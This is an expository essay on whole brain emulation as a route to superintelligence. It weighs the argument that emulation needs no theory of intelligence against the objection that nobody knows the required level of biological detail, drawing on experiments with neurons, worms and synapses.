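# Whole brain emulation as a path to superintelligence, and the objection that the required level of detail is unknown

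## Whole brain emulation and the argument that it needs no theory of intelligence

Whole brain emulation, also called "uploading", is a proposed way of making a machine intelligence by copying a working brain. Researchers would scan one brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a software model, and run the model on a computer, where it should behave in essentially the same way as the original. Nobody has emulated a human brain. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out what the project would require. It followed a 2007 workshop with neuroscientists and engineers.

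Bostrom returned to whole brain emulation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which presents it as one of several paths to superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Emulation is attractive because its builders would not have to know how intelligence works if they could copy a brain that has it.

A neuron is a cell that takes in signals from other cells and sends out its own when those signals add up to enough. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* gives figures of tens of billions of neurons and more than 100 trillion connections for a human brain.

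### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing. A program that lets a laptop run games for an old console reproduces the console's memory and processor but not the voltages in its circuits, because the games don't depend on them. Sandberg and Bostrom apply the term to brains. They define an emulation as a one-to-one model that has all the relevant properties of the system, whereas a simulation has only some of them.

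"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" gives a stricter definition of simulation and emulation. Suppose a brain has a state x(t), and a rule f turns that state and the current input I into the next state, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). A second rule, g, turns the state into output, so that O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer model with rules F and G simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a relabelling of the states. The outputs then match because the internal dynamics are the same, not because of the choice of G.

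Requiring an emulation's outputs to match the original's exactly would rule out brains, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences in the starting state grow until the outputs no longer match. Sandberg and Bostrom instead compare the model's error with the noise that brains already contain. If the error is smaller than the noise, the model follows a course that the original brain could have taken, and nobody could tell the difference in practice, so an emulation need not predict exactly what a particular person would have said.

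Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent an answer, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

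The definition leaves open which properties are relevant, and Sandberg and Bostrom call this a crucial issue. Zanichelli and colleagues propose a checklist for a "minimal brain emulation". The checklist includes a complete and verified connectome, connections that grow and disappear over time, and interacting systems of neuromodulators (chemicals that change how neurons respond). A model that meets the checklist counts as a candidate, but its accuracy still has to be measured separately.

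### Scanning, translation and simulation

Scanning turns a preserved brain into a stack of images. Bostrom describes how technicians might vitrify the brain after death, which turns the tissue into a kind of glass, then cut it into thin slices and scan them with an array of electron microscopes. Stains bring out structural and chemical properties. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signal away from it, can be 50 nanometres across or less, so Sandberg and Bostrom put the necessary resolution at around 5 nanometres. The cuts must also be clean enough for software to match each fibre across them. Even at a coarser resolution of 10 nanometres, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human brain would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of data, which would fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives.

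Translation turns the images into a model. Software corrects distortions, removes noise and fills in missing data. It then traces each neuron through the stack of images, finds the synapses and sorts the cells into types. This produces a connectome, but running the model also requires numbers, such as the strength of each synapse and how readily each neuron fires, and equations for how each type of part behaves. The plan is to estimate the numbers from the scan and take the equations from a library of neuron models.

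This is the least developed part of the 2008 plan. Randal Koene, who attended the workshop, objected in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview, *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), that the document dealt almost exclusively with acquiring structural data. It did not explicitly address system identification, which means using an unknown component's inputs and outputs to work out the rule it follows. For that reason he denied that the document was a roadmap. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* draws a similar line between scanning and "functionalization", and likens a scan to the weights of an artificial neural network, which are useless without the program that specifies what to do with them.

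Later work supports Koene. Electron microscopy captures very little about the receptors, ion channels and neurotransmitters that determine how strong a synapse is and how excitable a cell is, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem. Their list of capabilities consists of recording brain function, mapping brain structure, and "emulation and embodiment". This makes recording from living brains a separate task, whereas in the 2008 list the scan was supposed to supply the functional information. Nobody can record every neuron in a living mammal's brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to remain extremely hard. They propose instead to learn how structure maps to function in small animals and then apply the mapping to larger brains.

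Simulation here means running the model, however faithful the model is. The computer begins from a starting state and, at each time step, updates every component and passes the results to the components connected to it. This requires memory to hold the model, processors to update it and fast links between the processors. The simulated activity drives the behaviour of a virtual body or a robot, which sends sensory signals back to the model. Bostrom considers a basic virtual body and environment easy compared with everything else.

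### The premises

Sandberg and Bostrom list the assumptions behind the project. Five of them make up the core of the argument:

1. **Computability.** A Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, can compute brain activity, or else the uncomputable part has no relevant effect on behaviour.
2. **Non-organicism.** Emulating a brain does not take total understanding of it, only knowledge of the component parts and how they interact.
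3. **Scale separation.** Somewhere between the atom and the whole brain there is a cut-off, such that a complete database of the brain at that scale is enough to reproduce what the brain does.
4. **Component tractability.** Researchers can understand the parts at that scale well enough to simulate them accurately.
5. **Simulation tractability.** A computer that people could actually build can run the resulting model.

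If a scan can also fill the database, it follows that the running model will do what the brain did, including anything intelligent, even if nobody can explain how the brain did it.

Computability is the least disputed premise in this literature. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional tests to guide complex "fidelity" tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, see no fundamental reason why a computer could not run an individual human brain in enough biophysical detail to behave indistinguishably from the original. But a computable process may still take too long to compute in practice, so the argument needs a separate premise that the simulation is tractable.

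An example from Sandberg and Bostrom illustrates the case for non-organicism. Suppose the brain binds features into concepts through synchronised oscillations, which arise from the properties of neurons and their networks. A correct model of the neurons and networks will then oscillate too, even if its builders don't know the binding theory.

Scale separation, component tractability and simulation tractability must all hold at the same scale. Bostrom considers the extreme case of emulating a brain particle by particle with the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics. This would need no biology, since physicists already have the equation, but it would take unattainable amounts of computing power and data. At the other extreme, a model built from a few dozen brain regions would need little computing power, but someone would first have to work out what each region computes,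 which is very close to having a theory of intelligence. The right scale would have to lie in between, fine enough to model with ordinary cell biology and coarse enough to run on a real computer. Sandberg and Bostrom rank eleven candidate levels of detail, and they accept that if no scale separates in the required way, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

### What the argument claims about theory

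In chapter 2 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that emulation requires "no fundamental conceptual or theoretical breakthrough" and does not depend on figuring out how human cognition works. He says in the same passage that it does depend on understanding "the low-level functional characteristics of the basic computational elements of the brain". Bostrom (2014) repeated the claim for a general audience in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, writing that emulation would require very sophisticated technologies "but no new deep theoretical breakthrough".

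Sandberg and Bostrom are more guarded. They argue that there is little need to understand the whole system, but add that brain emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding". Researchers need theory to recognise which data matter, since no scan records everything. They also need some understanding of higher-level brain activity to test a model, because otherwise they could not tell whether it works.

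Even if emulation needs no theory of how intelligence arises from the brain's parts, it needs a theory of the parts themselves. Bostrom thought in 2014 that reasonable models of many types of neuron were already available, though he expected the libraries of models to need a great expansion. The claim that emulation needs no breakthrough is therefore partly a forecast that existing models of neurons and synapses will need extending but not replacing. If that forecast is wrong, emulation will need new theory about how neurons and synapses work.

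Emulation's need for theory is also a matter of degree. Bostrom says that emulation relies less on theoretical insight than artificial intelligence does, and that better technology reduces the insight required. With poor scanners and slow computers, researchers need more abstract models, which take more understanding to build.

### What would count as success

Sandberg and Bostrom set out a ladder of success criteria:

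| Level | Name | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the objects at some size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list together, with an entry for each object in the brain |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with basic brain-like activity, such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness |
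| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity more like the original brain's than any other's, with most memories and skills intact |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a particular social role, such as a normally human job |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the same kind as the original's |
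| 6c | Personal identity emulation | A continuation of the original person |

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* does not count a parts list, a scan or a database as emulation, and it sets aside philosophical questions about experience and identity. The argument about superintelligence does not depend on answering those questions, because it requires only a machine that does intellectual work, which is roughly the paper's "social role-fit" criterion.

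An emulation could do useful intellectual work without being an exact copy of a person. Bostrom separates a high-fidelity emulation, which keeps the original's knowledge, skills and values, from two cruder kinds. A distorted emulation would have some non-human dispositions but could do mostly the same intellectual labour as the original. A generic emulation would be something like an infant, with none of the adult's memories but able to learn most of what people normally learn. He thinks the first emulations would probably be of a lower grade, humanlike but not copies of anyone. As a rule of thumb, he counts a model of a human brain as an emulation only if it can express coherent verbal thoughts or can learn to.

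A scan that lost a person's memories might therefore still be good enough if the emulation could learn. To learn, it would need correct rules for how synapses change with experience, and a still image of a dead brain does not show synapses changing.

### From emulation to superintelligence

A faithful emulation of an ordinary person would be about as intelligent as that person. Bostrom's path from there to superintelligence depends on things people can do to software but not to brains.

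The simplest way to get from an emulation to superintelligence is to run the emulation faster. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces a comparison from Bostrom's book between neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, and a modern microprocessor, which runs at about two billion cycles a second. The ratio of about ten million is not the speed-up, because updating one neuron takes many processor operations. If an emulation ran at 1,000 times human speed, it would do a year of thinking in 8.76 hours. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of thinking in the same time.

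The second method is copying. Once one emulation exists, its owners can make as many copies as their hardware will hold and train each in a different field. Bostrom suggests that a single scanned brain might be enough to capture most of the economic gain. But copying and speed are not interchangeable. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times the speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel are only a bit quicker than one. Both methods also require more computing power, since a thousand copies, or one copy at a thousand times the speed, need about a thousand times the processing power of one emulation in real time. The more detail the model has to include, the fewer copies a given computer can run, or the more slowly it must run them.

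Programmers could also edit an emulation by adding neurons to one area of the cortex, or by making the cells there more excitable, and see whether it did better. This trial and error needs little theory, though nobody knows how much it would improve the emulation. Bostrom says that more fundamental redesign would count as artificial intelligence rather than emulation.

A fast human mind may not count as superintelligence. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called it "weak superintelligence", and Bostrom concedes that a human-like mind might go mad or stagnate over thousands of subjective years. Faster thinking would also not speed up physical experiments. Bostrom answers that fast minds, large collectives of minds and qualitatively smarter minds could each, over time, develop the technology to create the other two. Creating qualitatively smarter minds might still require a theory of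 intelligence, but sped-up emulations could do the research.

Bostrom does not expect emulation to be the first path to superintelligence to succeed. He thinks work towards it would probably lead to "neuromorphic AI", which borrows some of the brain's principles without copying any brain, before anyone had completed even a crude emulation. AI researchers of the time disagreed about how much emulation would help. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports a survey in which 46% of respondents from conferences on artificial general intelligence picked whole brain emulation as an approach likely to contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, but none of those from among the 100 most cited authors in AI did.

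## The required level of detail and the objection that nobody knows it

Sandberg and Bostrom rank levels of detail from the coarsest model of a brain to the finest, adapting a ranking that John Fiala presented at the 2007 workshop. From level 4 onwards, each level includes everything in the previous one and adds to it.

| Level | Name | What the model contains or adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
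| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Brain areas as functional modules, and the links between them |
| 3 | Analog network population | Groups of neurons and their connections, with activity averaged over time |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | The firing of neurons and the changing states of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents, voltages and modulation states |
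| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and levels of gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together into larger units |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those units sit, and the cell's internal geometry |
| 10 | Single molecules | The positions and random behaviour of individual molecules |
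| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Level 4 includes spiking models, which treat each neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Level 5 includes compartment models, which divide each neuron into many small electrical segments, each with its own voltage and ion channels (pores that let charged atoms cross the cell's membrane).

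Finer models need less understanding but more data and computing power, as Bostrom's two extreme cases illustrate. A fine-grained model needs an enormous number of simple facts, such as the position of each molecule, while a coarse one needs a small amount of very complex information, such as the content of a mental process. Sandberg and Bostrom think the computing demands of level 11 may be fundamentally out of reach, and that quantum limits on scanning could be an even bigger obstacle at that level.

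### Scale separation

A coarse model can replace a fine one only where there is scale separation, which means that large-scale behaviour does not depend on the exact small-scale dynamics. The model can then summarise the small scale instead of simulating it. In a laser, atoms interacting with an oscillating electromagnetic field produce a few patterns of light that grow and decay, and a simulation of the patterns alone can be accurate. A computer's logic operations are separate from its electric currents in the same way, so an emulator can work with bits. Turbulence in a fluid has no such separation, so nobody can predict the large-scale flow without simulating the small-scale flow too.

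It isn't obvious which of these a brain resembles. Sandberg and Bostrom mention an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions, so very small disturbances can sometimes grow until they change behaviour. That is a reason to model neurons individually instead of averaging over them, but it leaves open whether a model must also include their molecules.

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest several places where there might be a scale separation, meaning a level at which the brain can be modelled without including the finer detail below it. A simple model of a synapse's effect on signals might replace its detailed chemistry, or concentrations might replace individual molecules. They think it less likely that small columns of cortex could replace single neurons. Without a separation at some scale, emulation would fail, because details left out of the model would keep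 altering what happens at the modelled scale, and the model's rules would not be enough to determine what happens next.

### Expert guesses about the level

An informal poll at the 2007 workshop produced a rough consensus on levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought some elements might need level 8 or 9, at least at first, but that most of a mature emulation could run at levels 4 to 5 once researchers understood the basics. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing an individual brain, but that level 6 or finer was probably necessary to capture everything that ion channels and chemical signalling inside cells contribute. The group was small and already interested in emulation; Sandberg and Bostrom thank only thirteen participants by name. They nevertheless built their plan around levels 4 to 6.

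A much larger survey has not produced agreement either. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) asked 312 neuroscientists how brains store long-term memories. About 70% agreed that memories are stored primarily in connections and synaptic strengths rather than in molecular or subcellular details. Yet a majority also said that reading a memory out of a static brain would require the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. The two answers are compatible, because a synapse's strength might hold the memory but be possible to infer only from its molecules. The response rates were low, at 12% for memory specialists and 7% for the other group. Memory is also only part of what an emulation has to reproduce.

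Sandberg and Bostrom also made informal estimates of whether emulation would need various features beyond ordinary signalling across synapses:

| Chance that emulation needs it | Feature | Difficulty if so |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very likely | Short-term adaptation of synapses; undiscovered neurotransmitters, neuromodulators and ion channels | Minor |
| Likely | The spinal cord | Minor |
| Somewhat likely | Signals that diffuse between cells; the body's chemistry; new neurons and remodelled connections | Medium |
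| Possible | Glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) | Minor |
| Possible | Electrical effects of neurons on their neighbours | Medium |
| Very unlikely | True randomness | Medium to profound |
| Very unlikely | The brain's activity at the moment of scanning; quantum computation; analog computation | Profound |

They thought most of the features they were most likely to need would be easy to add, and they rated everything that might make the plan fail as very unlikely. Good evidence supports some of these ratings. By one calculation, quantum states in neurons would break down about ten orders of magnitude faster than neurons operate. People have also recovered after near-drowning in cold water stopped their brain activity, so memory and personality don't depend on continuous brain activity.

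The "minor" rating for undiscovered neuromodulators is harder to accept. Sandberg and Bostrom justify it by saying that new ones should resemble the 200 or more already known. But elsewhere in the same document they call quantitative models of how neuromodulators act "a sizeable challenge", and this applies to the known ones too. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues reported that most brain models still left out neuromodulation.

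### The objection, premise by premise

The unknown-detail objection makes an argument out of this ignorance:

1. An emulation succeeds only if it accounts for every biological detail that matters to the behaviour it is meant to reproduce.
2. Nobody knows which details those are.
3. Finding out requires theory about how neurons and synapses compute.
4. The path to emulation is therefore not free of new theory, and nobody can date its end from trends in scanning and computing.

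The first premise is close to the definition of an emulation as a model with all the relevant properties. It allows a model to summarize the effects of a detail without representing the detail itself, wherever scale separation holds.

There is little dispute that the required level of detail is unknown. Zanichelli and colleagues describe which details a faithful emulation needs as "a central, unresolved question". They list gap junctions (direct electrical links between neurons), particular proteins, glia and neuromodulators among the features whose importance remains poorly understood. Their checklist for a minimal emulation requires at least neurons divided into compartments, which is roughly level 5.

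The disagreement is over the third premise. An argument for it comes from console emulators. An engineer knows that an emulator can ignore voltages because she knows that the console's circuits exist to carry out logic. Someone who examined the chip without knowing this would find voltages, temperatures and stray electric fields, all changing as the machine ran, and would have trouble deciding which to copy.

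Even if all three premises are true, emulation might still be possible without a theory of intelligence. A good theory of how synapses change with use might be enough. But the objection removes an advantage that Sandberg and Bostrom claimed for emulation over artificial intelligence. They said AI lacked "any clear metric of how far we are from success", and if the required level of detail is unknown, emulation has the same problem.

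### Can a model skip the molecules?

The physicist Richard Jones (2014), in *Your mind will not be uploaded*, argues that the required level is the molecular one. He accepts that the brain is a computer of some kind, but contrasts it with the processor in a mobile phone. No two processors are identical atom for atom, and nobody could simulate one at the quantum level, yet engineers can predict what a processor will do before it is made. They can do this because they designed its circuit elements with sharp thresholds, so that much variation among the atoms leaves the ones and zeros unchanged. Nobody designed the brain, so Jones sees no reason to expect a "digital abstraction layer" there. Processing information in a brain also physically alters the connections that process it.

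Jones then argues that the basic unit of biological computing is the molecule. Ion channels, receptors and the proteins that release neurotransmitters all work by changing shape in response to their surroundings. A single protein can act as a logic gate, because when one chemical binds to it, it can start or stop producing another. Neurons inherited this machinery from much older cells. A cell-scale model replaces the molecular machinery with equations whose parameters differ from synapse to synapse and change over time. Without an understanding of the molecules, someone would have to measure those parameters at every synapse. Jones concludes that a true simulation must work at the molecular scale, which is beyond any foreseeable computer. In *The Utopia of the Machines* (2016), a review of the economist Robin Hanson's book on a society of emulations, he adds that an emulation able to learn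 would need both a molecular snapshot and a molecularly accurate model of brain development and plasticity.

Hanson, who had attended the 2007 workshop, answered the review in *Reply to Jones on Ems* (2016). He points out that evolution uses modules and general-purpose parts too, such as one main type of muscle and one main system for fast signals. Engineers have also built replacements for some organs without modelling their molecules, including the artificial ears that 200,000 people were using at the time. He also argues that a signal processor works only if it keeps its signals from mixing with its other physical properties. On this view, an emulation needs only the few dimensions that carry signals and the way each part turns inputs into outputs.

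Hanson is right that Jones is too quick to infer from the brain's evolution that an emulation needs molecular detail. Scale separation can occur without a designer. For example, chemists can use concentrations instead of tracking individual molecules when large numbers of them mix freely. But Sandberg and Bostrom note that molecules don't always mix freely inside cells. The tiny spines that carry many synapses also contain so few molecules of some kinds that chance events among them make a difference. The required level of detail may therefore vary from one part of a neuron to another.

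The artificial ear is weaker evidence than it seems, because its designers knew what an ear does and could check whether their device did it. Sandberg and Bostrom say researchers lack a good account of the inputs, outputs and function of even heavily studied parts of the brain, such as cortical columns, which is one reason they recommend starting with the retina. Hanson's recipe begins with identifying the dimensions that carry signals, which nobody knows how to do for most of the brain. He also says most people who think emulation is possible expect scans to need substantial chemical detail. So he and Jones agree that wiring is not enough, but differ over how much chemistry a model has to include.

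### Neuromodulation and emulation's standing

In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) criticizes the idea that wiring alone is enough to emulate a brain. A wiring diagram leaves out serotonin, dopamine and many other neuromodulators, which can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts or silence an entire circuit. Drugs can quickly bring on sleep or excitement, probably without changing the connectome. This is a good argument against a model built only from a connectome, but a much weaker one against the 2008 plan, because level 5 includes modulation states.

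Mandelbaum also argues that, for any version of the plan, emulation is no longer the best prospect for superintelligence if the properties that matter lie far below the neuron, because its appeal was that it seemed to require less knowledge and less data. He writes that the lower the level, the more we will need to know. But by Sandberg and Bostrom's trade-off, a finer model needs more facts about one particular brain and less theory about what its parts are for. An emulation at level 10 might need hardly any theory of the brain and still be hopelessly impractical. Avoiding theory therefore becomes less of an advantage as the required level gets finer.

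Mandelbaum also argues that emulations might lack motivation. The route from emulation to superintelligence assumes that the copies will work on the problems they are given. If the scan left out whatever makes people want things, the copies might do nothing, and getting them to act would take another conceptual breakthrough. Part of his argument relies on the disputed idea that wanting something involves feeling a certain way. The worry doesn't depend on that idea, since drugs that act on neuromodulators change people's motivation, and a model without neuromodulators could be inert whether or not it felt anything.

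### Finding the level by trial and error

Sandberg and Bostrom expected experiments to show which level of detail is required. Researchers would emulate a small piece of nervous system at several resolutions and compare each version with the original. If a version worked, they could infer that the piece has scale separation at that resolution or a coarser one. Zanichelli and colleagues now propose a similar "detail-first" strategy, in which researchers would collect functional, structural and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish larvae and flies, and use the data to find out which details a model can omit.

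This is the best reply to the third premise, because it substitutes experiment for theory. A researcher who removes a feature from a model and sees no change has some evidence that the feature is unnecessary, even without knowing how the brain works. The results can be hard to interpret, though. A model may fail because of a missing detail, a badly set parameter or the wrong equations. Sandberg and Bostrom also describe experiments in which different sets of ion-channel values reproduced the same neural activity, so a model can match a recording for the wrong reasons and then fail under untested conditions.

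The required level of detail also depends on how long the emulation must stay accurate. Sandberg and Bostrom think a model could probably ignore the growth of new neurons if it only had to run faithfully for a few days, since that growth takes more than a week. An emulation meant to do years of research might have to include it. Results from small animals also may not carry over to larger ones. Many neurons in a simple animal have a recognisable counterpart in every other member of the species, so researchers can pool data, but in larger brains they will probably have to treat each neuron as unique.

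Trial and error may therefore find the required level of detail without a theory. But the forecast still fails, because nobody can tell from the price of microscopes or processors how many rounds of experiment the search will take.

### Modelling a finer level to be safe

Another way to handle not knowing the required level of detail is to include more than is likely to matter. Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to do this, because their builders won't yet know what they can leave out. Extra detail requires more computing power, but getting the data for it is the harder problem. In 2008 they thought microscopes already had the resolution needed for level 5 or coarser. At finer levels, higher resolution helps little, and a scan has to identify proteins, their states, metabolites and RNA.

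Even at levels 4 and 5, a scan has to reveal what each synapse does. Excitatory and inhibitory synapses usually look different under an electron microscope, but a synapse's strength is harder to see. Many synapses are "silent", meaning they produce no ordinary response because they lack AMPA receptors, the proteins behind a neuron's fast reaction to the transmitter glutamate. Sandberg and Bostrom reported that silent synapses look like active ones in electron micrographs, and took this as evidence against inferring a synapse's function from its structure. They proposed staining for AMPA receptors as well.

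In *Filopodia are a structural substrate for silent synapses in adult neocortex*, Vardalaki, Chung and Harnett (2022) later reported a possible visual sign of silent synapses. They expanded brain tissue from four adult mice and labelled the receptors on 2,234 protrusions from neurons in the visual cortex. About 30% were filopodia, which are thin and have no distinct head, and these lacked AMPA receptors. The researchers then released glutamate onto individual protrusions in brain slices. All 21 ordinary spines responded, and none of the 22 filopodia did. If this holds generally, software could identify many silent synapses by their shape.

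Spotting silent synapses automatically may not be so simple. *Isochronic development of cortical synapses in primates and mice* reports that filopodia are extremely rare in the visual cortex of adult mice, at about 0.005 per micrometre of dendrite (the branches on which a neuron receives signals), compared with 0.69 synapses. This conflicts with the experiment by Vardalaki and colleagues, partly because the two studies define filopodia differently. The first excluded any protrusion that forms the receiving side of a synapse, whereas about 86% of the filopodia in the second had a partner on the sending side. An automatic rule would have to specify which protrusions count. A stain for AMPA receptors would not identify every silent synapse either. *Activation of silent synapses driven by emerging technologies* reports that some have the receptors but stay silent because the sending neuron releases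 too little transmitter.

Silent synapses are one example of a general problem, which is that modellers must guess every quantity the scan cannot supply. Vardalaki and colleagues labelled three synaptic proteins, while a database that Sandberg and Bostrom cite lists about 3,000 human proteins related to synapses, though many of them probably play no part in signalling. The ion-channel experiments suggest that guessing would be difficult, because although several different sets of values worked, each set had to be fairly precise. A detailed model that relies on many guesses could therefore easily do worse than a coarse one with measured values.

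Recordings from the living brain would reduce the guessing. In the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 40% chance that a structural map of an animal's brain, together with recordings from other members of its species, could in theory yield an emulation with the animal's long-term memories. With recordings from the same animal, the median rose to 62%. For a human brain preserved after death, recordings from the same person are available only if they were made while the person was alive.

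In principle, a machine that took the brain apart molecule by molecule and recorded each one would avoid having to infer function from images. Sandberg and Bostrom discuss this possibility but say that nobody has produced a detailed design. Emulating the brain in more detail than may be necessary reduces the need to know which details matter, but it is unclear how to measure the extra detail with existing methods.

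### Settling for a generic emulation

A generic emulation, without any particular person's memories, might be enough for the path to superintelligence. It could use species averages for many of its parameters. Misreading some of the silent synapses in the scan would not matter much, as long as the model had about the right proportion of them in the right places.

This greatly relaxes the demands on scanning. But if only certain combinations of ion-channel values make a neuron behave normally, averaging the values from several normal neurons may produce a combination that doesn't work. In that case, builders would have to copy whole combinations from real cells.

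A generic emulation also depends more heavily on learning than a copy of an individual does. Sandberg and Bostrom think models that give each synapse a single changeable strength are very likely too simple. They expect a handful of variables per synapse to cover most of what researchers have observed, but they could not say whether a model must also include the chain of chemical reactions behind changes in the synapse. Long-term change in neurons also involves gene expression, which belongs to level 7. The chemistry of learning is common to the whole species, so even a generic emulation has to get it right.

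## What experiments on neurons, worms and flies show about the detail needed

Experiments on small nervous systems have begun to replace guesses about the required level of detail. Most test spiking models (level 4) or compartment models (level 5). In each, researchers compare a model's predictions with a neuron's firing or an animal's brain activity or behaviour.

### One cortical neuron

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) trained artificial neural networks to imitate a neuron, to find out how much the simple neurons of a spiking model leave out. These networks consist of layers of simple units, and training adjusts the connections between them. The more layers a network needs to imitate the neuron accurately, the more complicated the neuron's way of turning inputs into output.

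The neuron they imitated was itself a computer model, a detailed compartment model of a pyramidal cell (a large excitatory neuron) from a rat's cortex. They fed it random synaptic inputs and recorded when it fired, to the millisecond. The artificial network received the same inputs and had to predict the firing.

The baseline was the kind of neuron that spiking models use, which a network with a single unit between input and output could imitate. Imitating the pyramidal cell took seven layers with 128 channels each. That network accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell body's voltage and scored 0.991 for predicting spikes, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The version published in *Neuron* in 2021 puts the requirement at five to eight layers.

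Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors. The current through them depends on the local voltage, which depends on activity at neighbouring synapses, so the neuron can't simply add up its inputs. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model, one hidden layer was enough.

The number of layers needed, and so how complicated a neuron looks, depends on how exactly the model has to match it. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, a follow-up from 2023, notes that the imitation was nearly as good with four layers. The review *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes a study from 2003 in which two layers were enough, but earlier work of this kind tried to match average firing rates, not the timing of each spike.

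This is good evidence that a level 4 unit is a poor copy of a cortical pyramidal cell. It can't show that level 5 is sufficient, because the target was a level 5 model, not a living cell. It is also unclear how much of the complexity a working brain uses. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the research centre where the three authors work, equates one such neuron with roughly 600 to 900 simple units but leaves that question to future work.

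The experiment also gives some support to scale separation. The trained network contains no ion channels or dendrites, yet it fires almost exactly when the compartment model does and runs several orders of magnitude faster. *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry* (Davison and Appukuttan, 2022) discusses later work that uses trained networks this way to speed up simulations of cortical circuits. An emulation might therefore be able to leave out the electrical details of each neuron, but somebody has to build the detailed model first, because the network learns from it.

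### The worm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. Researchers published a map of their connections in 1986, but nobody has yet emulated the animal. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the main attempts. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can produce basic crawling, but its simulated neurons drive the body without receiving sensory signals back. BAAIWorm, from 2024, includes this sensory feedback and reproduces the worm's zigzag path towards a chemical. It models 136 of the neurons, using compartments less than 2 micrometres long and 14 types of ion channel. Its builders had electrical recordings from only five of the neurons to check against, and they set the properties of the synapses by optimisation to make the model's activity resemble real recordings.

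Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on the worm at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that the failure to emulate it shows that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information. He is probably right, but the failure is weak evidence for his claim. Nobody has measured most of the electrical properties that a level 5 model of the worm requires, so the models might fail for lack of data even if level 5 is the right level.

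Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested the wiring much more directly in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They engineered worms in which a pulse of light could activate a single neuron while a fluorescent protein showed the calcium activity of the others. In 113 worms, they stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched which others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons this way, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. By a strict statistical test, 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, had a functional connection, meaning that activity in the first neuron reliably changed activity in the second.

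They then simulated the same stimulations in a model built from the connectome, which allowed for signals travelling along indirect routes. Neurons with a direct synapse between them were more likely to have a functional connection, but the model predicted the sizes of the responses poorly. R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, was below zero, meaning the predictions were less accurate than using the average response for every pair. The researchers next adjusted the strengths and signs of the existing connections to fit the measured responses as closely as possible. This improved the fit, but it was still poor.

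Part of the explanation is that neurons also signal outside synapses. A neuron can release neuropeptides (small protein-like molecules) from packets called dense-core vesicles. The peptides diffuse through the surrounding fluid and can affect any neuron with a matching receptor, even if no synapse connects the two. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed to release the packets' contents. The mutants had fewer functional connections, and their responses matched the wiring somewhat better.

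The neuron RID, for example, has only a few weak outgoing synapses, yet many neurons responded when the researchers stimulated it. Based on the wiring, three types of neuron should not have responded, but they responded strongly in normal worms and weakly or not at all in the mutants. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through these peptides. Their signals were about as fast as those between other pairs, so the peptides do more than slowly adjust the worm's mood or alertness.

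A model of the worm therefore needs information about neuropeptides that no connectome contains. It might be enough to know which neurons release which peptides, which neurons have the receptors, and the rough concentrations, without tracking individual molecules. That would put the requirement at about level 5 or 6. Sandberg and Bostrom rated it "somewhat likely" that emulation would need signals that diffuse between cells, which now looks too cautious for the worm. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers have identified 461 matching pairs of peptides and receptors in the worm, but no simulation of it includes neuropeptides.

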